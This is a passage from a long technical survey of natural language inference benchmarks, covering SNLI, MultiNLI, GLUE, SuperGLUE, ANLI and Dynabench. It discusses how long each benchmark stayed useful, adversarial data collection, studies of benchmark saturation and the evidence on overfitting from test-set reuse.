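GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview matched people on the common constructions but scored far below them on the look-alikes. GPT-4o labeled as a contradiction the hypothesis that the apples were completely fresh before the purchase. Three worked examples from SNLI helped neither model in the first experiment, but three from the new data raised GPT-4o's score from 88% to 96%. SNLI pairs evidently give a model little guidance about this kind of meaning.

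Part of the gap between models and people depends on how Scivetti and colleagues measured the human score. They used the rate at which a second member of the research team agreed with the first member's label, so the score describes linguists who knew what the experiment was about. Some labels are also debatable. "Bought apples fresh" strictly describes the apples at the moment of purchase, so a cautious reader could label the hypothesis about the time before the purchase neutral. That reading would not justify GPT-4o's answer, and these doubts cannot explain the whole 25-point difference.

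Supplying knowledge about words can still help, as it did with KIM in 2018. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) used ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts, to look up how the words of the two sentences are related. It sorted the relations by whether they preserve the meaning, as from "dog" to "animal", or break it, as from "dog" to "cat", and added the result to the prompt. Accuracy rose by more than 10% for some models, mostly on pairs that are not entailments. The models must already have had some of this vocabulary, so part of the benefit probably comes from pointing them to the relation that decides the label.

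### Reading old failures as current limits

These failures do not show that language models in general cannot understand simple sentences. Bowman (2021), who led the work on SNLI, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers had become so wary of hype that they often underclaimed, describing the best current systems as less capable than they were.

A 2017 experiment inserted distracting sentences into the passages of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. The best model of the time scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, the XLNet model scored 89 and 69, making about half as many errors on the altered version. Papers nevertheless went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current deep learning.

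Careful analysis takes time, so it can lag behind new models. In Bowman's random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%. A reader who compares the newest model's successes with BERT's failures may dismiss the successes as an illusion.

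*UNMASK* (2026) introduces an automatic way of finding shortcuts, but still tests it on BERT, a model from 2018. After ordinary training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84.6% there and 52.4% on HANS, with 9.5% on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap. Training it to avoid the shortcuts that the method found raised the last figure to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. BERT is a reasonable choice for this experiment because its weakness is well documented and makes the effect of a remedy easy to see. However, its HANS score, though published in 2026, does not show how models from 2026 perform.

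Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The table gives these details for the tests described above.

| Test | Newest models in it | How the researchers chose the items |
|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues' word swaps | 2018, without pretraining on whole sentences | rules that target word knowledge |
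| HANS | 2018 | templates on which word overlap misleads |
| contrast sets | 2019 | hand edits, made without looking at models' answers |
| MERGE | 2024 | automatic word swaps that keep the label |
| slang, emoji and fillers | 2024 | automatic rewriting that keeps the label |
| look-alike constructions | 2024 | sentences that resemble a more common pattern |

None of these models is close to the best of 2026, so their scores do not show the limits of current models, though current models may still have the same weaknesses. On the look-alike constructions, accuracy more than doubled from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that the architecture of these models may cause the weaknesses. Their evidence for this is weak, because they tested only five models from two companies, all from 2024 or earlier.

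Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made up only of those mistakes, and similar models will do badly on it for the same reason. Bowman adds that, because some labels are matters of opinion, one could even assemble a set on which a careful person scores zero. SEA-NLI filtered its pairs by DeBERTa's mistakes, so DeBERTa's score on them does not measure its ability. HANS and the contrast sets do not have this problem, because their sentences were chosen by principle and not by a model's answers.

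Bowman worries about underclaiming for practical reasons. People who run a system and can see that it works are unlikely to trust critics who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore those critics' accurate warnings about bias. Downplaying progress also makes it harder to prepare for what more capable systems will do.

### Losing points while understanding the sentences

A model's SNLI score can also understate its ability, for instance if the model does not apply the one-photo rule. Contradictions make up a third of the test pairs. A reader who understood every sentence perfectly, but labeled one contradiction in six neutral because the sentences might describe different scenes, would lose about 5.5 points, as much as the gap between GPT-4o-mini and RoBERTa-large.

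Glockner and colleagues' pairs depend on the rule even more, since seven in eight of them are contradictions. A man who holds a saxophone could also be holding an electric guitar. The contradiction label relies on the assumption that a caption mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene, and so would have mentioned the guitar. This is a sensible convention for photo captions, but a model that answers "neutral" without having been told about it has read the sentence correctly.

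Doubtful gold labels have a similar effect. A model that answers neutral on the example of the woman with headphones agrees with nearly all of the later annotators but is still marked wrong.

Strictness is unlikely to explain all of a prompted model's errors, and variants like those in MERGE can help separate strictness from uncertainty. A model that follows a stricter rule should answer neutral to a disputed contradiction and to nearly all of its variants, because swapping "girl" for "woman" in both sentences does not affect whether they describe the same scene. A model that is unsure will switch between labels. In a similar check, one irrelevant word changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer on the pair about the man sweeping. Comparing a model's answers across variants, as well as with the gold label, would show how often each explanation applies.

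### Reliable behaviour and stronger senses of understanding

Much of the disagreement about whether models understand sentences comes from using "understand" in different senses. In one sense, a model understands certain sentences if it responds to them correctly and dependably. Anyone claiming this needs to state which sentences are covered, how much they may vary, and what counts as a right answer. Judged by SNLI's conventions, RoBERTa-large meets this standard fairly well for short captions in edited English, and slang makes almost no difference. It does not meet the standard for the same captions with fillers added, unless its training includes fillers. GPT-4o-mini is less accurate on the original captions but loses less accuracy when the wording becomes informal.

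Tests can refute the claim that a model understands inference more easily than they can establish it. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure proves that the model goes wrong somewhere near the original item, while a success covers only the variations that someone wrote. Ordinary test sets have the same limit, since a model that had memorised all 9,824 labelled SNLI test pairs would score 100%. Confidence in a model's reliability therefore has to come from testing it on many kinds of variation, and it grows most when the people who design the variations did not design the training data.

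Other people use "understanding" to mean something that correct behaviour cannot establish. Bowman discusses an influential 2020 paper in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. He finds the argument convincing if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. On that definition, a translation program that learned from text alone works without meaning, even if it has built a rich internal model of the world and consults it for every sentence.

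Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning predicts nothing about accuracy on a task that takes place entirely in text. Some researchers have cited it to explain why models use shortcuts on inference data, but Bowman objects that this confuses a claim about definitions with a finding about behaviour. He adds that the argument also does not support strong predictions about models fine-tuned to produce labels, or about those trained on images as well as text. Bender and Koller could consistently maintain that a text-only model had not learned what a dog is even if it correctly labelled every SNLI pair and every possible rewording.

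## The datasets built to replace SNLI and how long each lasted

By April 2017, less than two years after SNLI came out, Bowman and two colleagues at New York University had finished a corpus meant to replace it. Other replacements followed, most of them designed to repair a fault in the datasets before them. How long each one lasted depends on which event marks its end:

- The time to the human baseline runs until a model first beats the published human score.
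- The time to loss of separation runs until the best models score too close together for the test to rank them.
- The time until disuse runs until developers stop reporting the benchmark when they introduce new models.

Of these criteria, loss of separation between models is the closest to saturation as Akhtar and colleagues define it. The human baseline depends on how researchers measured human performance, and disuse depends partly on fashion.

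### MultiNLI and more kinds of text

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) gave two reasons for replacing SNLI. Its captions were so narrow in range that words such as "yesterday", "know" and "should" were too rare to affect a score. The best models were also already within a few points of human accuracy, which left little room for comparing them.

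The Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, fundraising letters, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the 9/11 attacks. The premises average 22.3 tokens, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. Half of the test pairs come from the other five, so that half measures how well a model handles genres it wasn't trained on.

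The writing method hardly changed, and workers again wrote one hypothesis for each label. For example, given the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", a worker wrote the neutral hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy".

Because workers still wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, the hypotheses still contained clues to that label, though Poliak and colleagues' results suggest that the clues were weaker than in SNLI. The labels were about as reliable as SNLI's, with all five annotators agreeing on 58.2% of the pairs, almost the same share.

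MultiNLI was much harder than SNLI at first. In the same set of experiments, ESIM scored 72.2% on MultiNLI and 86.7% on SNLI. A 2017 competition tested models that encode each sentence separately. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best single model reached 74.5% on genres included in the training data, and that results on other genres were much the same. The competition therefore gave little sign that varied text would remain an obstacle.

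Pretraining removed most of MultiNLI's difficulty within two years. The corpus's web page, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman), lists 82.1% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT in 2018. BERT reached 86.7% later that year, and RoBERTa reached 90.2% in 2019.

In December 2021, more than four years after MultiNLI's release, the leading system still scored slightly below people. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) lists its accuracy as 91.9% on genres that appear in the training data and 91.6% on the others. People scored 92.0% and 92.8% in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), for which Nangia and Bowman gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test pairs. A human score from 500 pairs has a standard error of at least 1.2 points, so people and the system were practically level.

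SNLI's human score of 87.7% is for individual annotators. On MultiNLI, individual annotators matched the gold label 88.7% of the time. RoBERTa passed that figure in 2019, so by the same measure MultiNLI lasted two years.

Accuracy has barely moved since. Aluguvelly's fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 90.55% in 2026. For prompted models, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports 81.5% for GPT-4o, 80.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 74.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Disputed labels are probably a larger handicap for MultiNLI than for SNLI. Madaan and colleagues report that ChaosNLI's new majority label differed from the original for 32% of its MultiNLI pairs and a quarter of its SNLI pairs.

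### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A model can do well on one dataset because its designers built it for that dataset. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, addressed this by averaging scores on nine existing tasks, with a public leaderboard and some private test data. Four of the tasks are forms of inference:

- MultiNLI;
- RTE, which merges data from four of the early entailment challenges;
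- QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question;
- WNLI, which turns puzzles about what a pronoun refers to into sentence pairs.

The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman published a human average of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports a record of 88.4 by early July. By this measure, GLUE lasted a little over a year, and models passed the published human score in less than two months.

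Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, and the details of the study support this. Their workers saw 20 practice examples per task, while models trained on hundreds of thousands for some tasks. On a task about duplicate questions, where the researchers struggled to write instructions that matched the labels, BERT scored 89.3% and people scored 80.4%. On examples where all five workers agreed, people's overall average rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. Models had evidently narrowed the gap by learning each dataset's labelling habits, as fine-tuned models do on SNLI.

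The average also hid uneven progress across the inference tasks. In May 2019, no system had beaten the 65.1% that always giving the most common answer would score on WNLI, while people scored 95.9%. A few months later, researchers had raised the best score to 90.4% by generating extra training data. Even in December 2021, the leading system on GLUE, with an average of 90.8, outscored people on only one of the four inference tasks, QNLI.

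SuperGLUE came out in May 2019 as a harder replacement for GLUE. Wang and colleagues asked other researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the suitable ones on both BERT and people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. Two of the eight tasks they kept, RTE and CommitmentBank, are inference tasks. RTE was already in GLUE. In CommitmentBank, the model must judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim inside a longer sentence. In one example, a speaker asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?", and the hypothesis is that they are setting a trend. The right answer is "unknown", because the speaker only asked.

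The first models tested on SuperGLUE scored nearly 20 points below the human average of 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed that average in 19 months. According to an updated version of *DeBERTa* (2020), a single model had reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and an ensemble led the leaderboard with 90.3 a week later. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that DeBERTa beat humans on average but not on every task.

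The single DeBERTa model led people by only 0.1 points overall. It beat them on three of the eight tasks, but on neither inference task. Its lead came from MultiRC, a reading test on which it averaged 76.0 and people 66.9. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and the model 91.9. Some of the human scores are also imprecise. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes baselines taken from the majority vote of five workers on 100 test items. With 100 items, a score of 90% has a standard error of three points, far more than DeBERTa's lead.

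The combined score was then no longer a goal for new models. Large language models could attempt the tasks without fine-tuning, though not very well at first. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) cites an average of 68.9 for GPT-3 with one worked example per task, more than 20 points below fine-tuned DeBERTa. RTE is still used as a separate test. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 88.5% on it, Mistral Large 3 85.6% and GPT-4o 80.1%, all below fine-tuned DeBERTa's 93.2%.

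### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) to last longer than GLUE had. To avoid easy pairs, they had crowd workers write pairs meant to fool a model. Challenge sets such as HANS also contain pairs that models get wrong, but researchers mostly write them to expose one known weakness, whereas ANLI's workers look for any weakness they can find.

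The first round worked like this:

1. Nie and colleagues trained BERT-large on SNLI and MultiNLI together.
2. A worker received a short Wikipedia passage as the premise, and a label to aim for. In one case, the passage described a Mexican journalist and mentioned his assassination, and the label was entailment.
3. The worker wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but might fool the model. Here it was that another individual "laid waste to" the journalist.
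4. The model labelled the pair immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label. It wrongly answered neutral, so the job was done. If it had answered correctly, the worker could have tried again, up to five times in all.
5. The worker suggested why the model had failed, in this case that it did not recognise the phrase "laid waste".
6. Two other people checked the label, and both chose entailment. If they had disagreed, a third person would have broken the tie, and Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which the checkers and the writer could not agree.
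7. The test set took only errors that the checkers had confirmed. The training set also included pairs that the model had labelled correctly.

For the next round, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, on the older data plus the first round's pairs. They tested each attempt against a randomly chosen copy so that workers could not exploit the quirks of one network, and they raised the limit to ten tries. For the third round, they added the second round's pairs to the training data and took premises from more sources, including news, fiction and court transcripts.

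| Round | Model to fool | Training pairs | Test pairs | Confirmed model errors | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, further trained | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% to about 8% as the models became harder to fool. Part of the improvement comes from replacing BERT with RoBERTa, which was the stronger model even before it was trained on any ANLI data. The error rate rose slightly in round 3, probably because of the new sources, since the rate on Wikipedia premises fell to 6.9%.

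BERT scored 0% on the first ANLI test set because that set contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 92.6% on SNLI but 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on ANLI's three rounds. When also trained on all the ANLI data, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%.

ANLI's longer premises and adversarial writing did not remove every clue to the label from its hypotheses. A RoBERTa trained on only the hypotheses of the whole collection scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3, where guessing would score about 33%. Adding the premise to the input improved the score by less than three points in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues concluded that the tests were too difficult for the best models to do better than guessing from the hypothesis. The scores are consistent with that, but also with RoBERTa having mostly learned how ANLI's workers phrase hypotheses for each label.

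### Later scores on ANLI

OpenAI's GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI in 2020. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described its few-shot accuracy in *Dynabench* as barely above random and took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance. Google's PaLM did a little better. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) gives one-shot scores on the first and easiest round of 52.6% for PaLM, 73.1% for the largest PaLM 2 and 60.5% for the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model.

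Fine-tuned models improved more on the harder rounds. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports DeBERTa-large scores of 78.7%, 66.9% and 62.3% on the three rounds. The scores on the two later rounds are each 18 points higher than RoBERTa's in 2019. DeBERTa was not among the models that workers had tried to fool, so some of the gain may come from making different mistakes from those models.

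Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that even the largest base models scored below 70% on the third round of ANLI when given worked examples, while the best scores on some of their other inference datasets reached 80% to 90%. Of the datasets, ANLI had the clearest room for improvement. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, from November 2026, reports averages over the three rounds of 71.4% for GPT-4o, 63.6% for Mistral Large 3 and 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, so these figures don't show how much they could still improve.

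The same study measured how much accuracy models kept when the nouns were deleted from the test pairs. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 26% on ANLI. The other two models also lost more on ANLI. A model that reads the pair properly should lose most of its accuracy without the nouns, so the remaining words in ANLI seem to offer fewer ways to reach the right label.

### Dynabench and continuous collection

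Nie and colleagues expected that they could collect another round if ANLI saturated. Kiela and colleagues then introduced Dynabench, an open web platform that made such rounds ongoing. Visitors write examples in a browser, a current model answers immediately, and other people check the examples it gets wrong. Dynabench began with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

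The fourth round of inference collection drew on more varied Wikipedia articles and asked workers to fool two models with different designs. Dynabench reported 170,294 inference examples in 2021, about a thousand more than in the three earlier rounds, so the new round had barely started. Published results from it are hard to find. The hate speech task completed four rounds of attack and retraining, and its final model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests.

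*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) changed how the platform scores models. Developers upload the model itself, and the platform runs it in the cloud and measures its memory use, speed and robustness as well as its accuracy. Anyone can also run an old uploaded model on a new round, which published scores alone would not allow. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for creating new tasks.

Collecting data this way is expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost per checked example at about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI, and expect it to rise as models become harder to fool. They argue that the extra cost could still be worthwhile if the data last longer. Language models have since taken over some of the work. In *VAULT* (2025), Llama 4 Scout writes the adversarial hypotheses and three other models vote on the labels. This is cheaper, but no person checks whether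 the model under attack was wrong.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the field's benchmarks were broken. They described all eight SuperGLUE tasks as effectively saturated less than two years after researchers had chosen them for their difficulty. But they thought that collecting examples that a model gets wrong was the wrong way to fix the benchmarks.

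They object that if workers keep only pairs that RoBERTa gets wrong, the test drops any skill RoBERTa has already mastered, even one essential to the task. Another model can then score well either by making fewer mistakes than RoBERTa or by making just as many on the kinds of pairs the test excludes. Developers could even aim for the second result, for instance by pretraining a new model on different text so that its errors differ from RoBERTa's.

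ANLI's first results contain a sign of this problem. The table shows three models that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data, including XLNet, a pretrained model that no worker had tried to fool.

| Model | SNLI | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 91.8% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
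| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa is the best of the three on SNLI and leads XLNet by six points on round 1, but XLNet is ahead on the rounds that workers wrote against RoBERTa. Those gaps are small for tests of about a thousand pairs, and only the round 3 gap comes close to statistical significance. Even so, RoBERTa loses its lead on the rounds where Bowman and Dahl's argument implies that it should.

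They propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

1. A good score should mean that the system handles the task reliably on that kind of text. The examples must cover the full range of language involved, and no shortcut should lead to a near-human score.
2. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. Where readers legitimately disagree, researchers can remove the example or ask models to predict how people's answers divide.
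3. The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
4. The benchmark should not reward harmful social bias, and researchers can attach separate tests for it.

Bowman and Dahl knew of no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task that met all four criteria. SNLI clearly fails the first, since a model can correctly label 70% of the pairs without seeing the premise. ANLI does better on labels, because other people checked every test pair and an expert found problems in only 3% to 4% of a sample. It does worse on size, with 1,000 to 1,200 test pairs per round.

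The third criterion, statistical power, becomes more expensive to meet as models improve. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 inference pairs with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, but they still preferred to spend the money on ordinary test sets. They also wanted experts to work alongside crowd workers, and pointed to a Chinese inference corpus whose makers paid small bonuses for avoiding overused words.

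### The case for adversarial collection

Kiela and colleagues answered several objections of this kind in a paper published the same month as Bowman and Dahl's. Their purpose was different. Ordinary test sets measure average performance, but a system in a critical role has to cope with the worst case.

They accepted that adversarial writing can produce unnatural text. A question-answering study had shown that training on adversarial examples alone made a model worse on ordinary questions, while training on both kinds did not. They therefore recommended testing on both kinds too, keeping every old round and any good fixed test set. To stop a dataset from depending on one model, they proposed having workers try to fool many models of different designs at once.

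They conceded that nobody can account for models that do not exist yet, but argued that several good models together probably come close enough to the real boundary between right and wrong answers. Scores are also hard to compare over time when the rounds keep changing, though machine translation researchers already work with a new test every year.

The dispute is about whether pairs that fool one model are hard in general. ANLI's results partly support the defenders. GPT-4o gets over a quarter of the pairs wrong even though no ANLI worker wrote pairs against it, so the difficulty is not only due to weaknesses specific to RoBERTa. But the comparison with XLNet suggests that ANLI is unreliable for comparing two models of similar strength when workers wrote the pairs to fool one of them.

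The two sides are closer on another way of using adversarial writers. Dynabench also reports how often people fool the current model, as a measure of how hard its mistakes are to find. Bowman and Dahl similarly suggest competitions that compare how hard it is to write valid examples that defeat each of several systems. Because people attack each system separately, no system gains from making different mistakes from its rivals. The results depend on the skill and pay of the people writing the examples, which is a serious problem when comparing results from different years.

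### Lifespans compared

The table applies the three measures to the fixed datasets, so it excludes Dynabench, whose test keeps changing. Most dates for loss of separation are the latest possible, because they come from papers that described a benchmark as already saturated. For SNLI, the date is when successive records became too close together to rank reliably.

| Benchmark | Released | Time to human baseline | Time to loss of separation | Time until disuse |
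|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2015 | about 1 year (single annotators) | about 4 years | 5 to 6 years |
| MultiNLI | 2017 | not reached after 4½ years (majority of five) | at most 4 years | 3 to 4 years |
| GLUE | 2018 | just over 1 year | at most 3 years | at most 4 years |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 19 months | at most 2 years | still in use after 2022 |
| ANLI | 2019 | no comparable human score | not lost by 2024 | at least 4 years |

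Of the four saturated benchmarks, SNLI reached its human baseline first but lasted longest by the other measures, so the time a benchmark takes to reach its human baseline is a poor guide to how long it stays useful. Similarly, Wang and colleagues called GLUE unsuitable in July 2019 because models had passed people, but its best score rose another 2.4 points by the end of 2021.

The disuse column is the least certain. Akhtar and colleagues drew their 60 benchmarks from developers' reports published between 2022 and 2025. The list includes SuperGLUE and ANLI but not SNLI, MultiNLI or GLUE. Researchers still use datasets that developers have dropped. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), for example, uses ANLI's third round to study how the length of worked examples affects a model.

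ANLI has separated models for longer than the other datasets built to replace SNLI, but it does not necessarily rank them by general ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is newer than GPT-4o, yet scores 14 points lower on ANLI and 8 points higher on RTE. RTE has only two labels, so models do not have to distinguish contradictions from neutral pairs. Part of the remaining spread in ANLI scores may therefore come from how each model makes that distinction when the prompt does not define it.

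## Why benchmarks wear out, and what happens to them afterwards

SNLI alone cannot show why benchmarks wear out, because several possible causes acted on it at once. Models improved, doubtful gold labels limited how high scores could go, and researchers tested against the same 9,824 pairs for years. Surveys of many benchmarks and experiments that rebuild old test sets from scratch help tell these causes apart.

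### Score curves from thousands of benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. For 654 of them, the record had changed often enough to give a usable curve (at least five entries over at least a year). Some benchmarks use several measures, so there were 1,079 curves. They sorted the curves into three groups using a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar shapes close together.

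| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| early rise, then almost flat | 378 | 35% |
| almost flat, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

SNLI's curve looks most like an early rise that flattens, because most of the gain up to 2021 came by the end of 2016.

Scores on a benchmark can level off because it has reached its ceiling, but Ott and colleagues note that methods may instead have stopped improving or researchers may have lost interest. Their analysis cannot distinguish these cases, partly because it measures each gain relative to the benchmark's first and last records, so a benchmark that stalled at 60% can look the same as one that stalled at 99%.

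Many benchmarks never get enough use to wear out. Only 661 of the 1,318 language benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together.

Papers With Code also missed many results. Ott and colleagues read 365 randomly chosen papers from the 7,595 that introduced or cited 20 of the datasets, and 14 of the 365 reported a new record. Scaled up, that makes about 291 record-setting papers, and the website had 95 of them, or a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could be anywhere from a fifth to two thirds. Gaps of this size could make a steadily rising curve look flat with a jump at the end.

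### Age and saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for causes more directly, by relating their saturation index to the properties of 60 text benchmarks. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers, kept only those used in at least five of the reports, and then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60.

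Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. This slight trend was not statistically significant. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, as the percentages suggest, two more saturated benchmarks in the younger group would nearly close the gap.

The table lists their other main comparisons.

| Comparison | Number of benchmarks | Result | Complication |
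|---|---|---|---|
| public or private test set | 52 and 8 | no meaningful difference | very few private tests |
| fixed choice of answers or free answers | 28 and 31 | no meaningful difference | none reported |
| English only or multilingual | 44 and 16 | English-only tests more saturated | multilingual tests 16 months younger on average |
| expert-written or crowdsourced | 24 and 18 | expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages | crowdsourced tests older on average |
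| known faults or none | 40 and 20 | tests with known faults more saturated | faulty tests 21 months older on average |

The result for expert-written tests is most relevant to SNLI, because crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. Experts can write harder questions, which leaves models more room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-curated tests that have stayed unsaturated for a long time. But they give no significance test for this comparison, and when they analysed all the properties together, only age and test size had consistent effects.

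### Problems with the comparison

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the best model on a benchmark scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, the index is 0.91 (very high saturation) with 500 test items but 0.37 (moderate) with 50,000. Larger tests would therefore appear less saturated even if test size had no influence on how models perform. Comparing test size with the plain gap between first and fifth place would avoid this circularity. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, but that follows from statistics alone.

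The finding on private tests is also weak, because it rests on only eight of them. The share of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by more than 50 percentage points between those with private tests and those without for a statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or even harm, but Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation.

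The effect of a benchmark's age is also ambiguous, because developers have more time to tune their models to an older benchmark, but models also improve over that time for unrelated reasons. Pretraining on ordinary text raised SNLI scores by several points, and it would have raised scores on a new test too. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the trend to cumulative exposure but acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify the mechanism.

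One of their own results counts against the exposure explanation. If tuning to a benchmark were the main cause of saturation, popular benchmarks should saturate faster than neglected ones of the same age. But after accounting for age, they found no significant correlation between saturation and either citations (0.22, p = 0.12) or the number of developers' reports that used a benchmark (0.05, p = 0.73). General progress would explain this better, although 60 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect of popularity.

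The sample also leaves out benchmarks that wore out completely. Most of its 60 benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports from 2022 or later and have an up-to-date leaderboard. SNLI, which developers had dropped by then, is not among them. These omissions probably make the link between age and saturation look weaker than it is.

The conference version lists GLUE and FrontierMath, a 2024 set of very hard mathematics problems, in place of the February preprint's MBPP and VizWiz. FrontierMath is newer than either of those, so the saturated share among young benchmarks should have changed, but it is 42.9% in both versions. One of the lists probably doesn't match the data exactly.

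### Repeated testing on the same items

Rebuilding a test set can show how much of a rise in scores comes from progress and how much from exposure to the original test items. One form of exposure is adaptive overfitting, in which researchers repeatedly adjust a model based on its test score, so that their choices gradually fit those particular items.

In theory the effect can be large. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a result that someone who has seen i scores on a test of N items can raise the next score by an amount on the order of √(i ÷ N). For 100 scores on SNLI's 9,824 pairs, that is about ten percentage points, up to a constant factor. The method, called a boosting attack, requires no skill at the task. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the sets that scored above chance, and combines them by majority vote.

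More answer options make it harder to overfit to a reused test set, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). SNLI has three labels, so it benefits much less from this effect than a test with a thousand categories.

Researchers don't behave like this attacker, and the evidence on ordinary practice is reassuring. Much of it comes from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website that splits each test set in two. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part throughout the competition and uses the other part only for the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) took these competitions as clear evidence of overfitting, because scores often fell on the second part.

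In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked 120 competitions and found little overfitting. In most of them, scores on the public and private parts of the test set agreed closely, and any overfitting among the best entries typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions had unusual test sets. In one competition the public part contained only 90 items, and in another the data came from seven people.

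Researchers use a famous benchmark for years, longer than a Kaggle competition lasts. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

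They divide the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

- an adaptivity gap, caused by fitting the old test items;
- a distribution gap, caused by differences between the kinds of images in the two tests;
- a sampling gap, caused by chance in drawing the new items.

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one percentage point of the drop at most. To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared old models with new ones. Newer models have been through more rounds of testing, so overfitting should make them lose more accuracy on a new test, but they lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much less accurate one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation.

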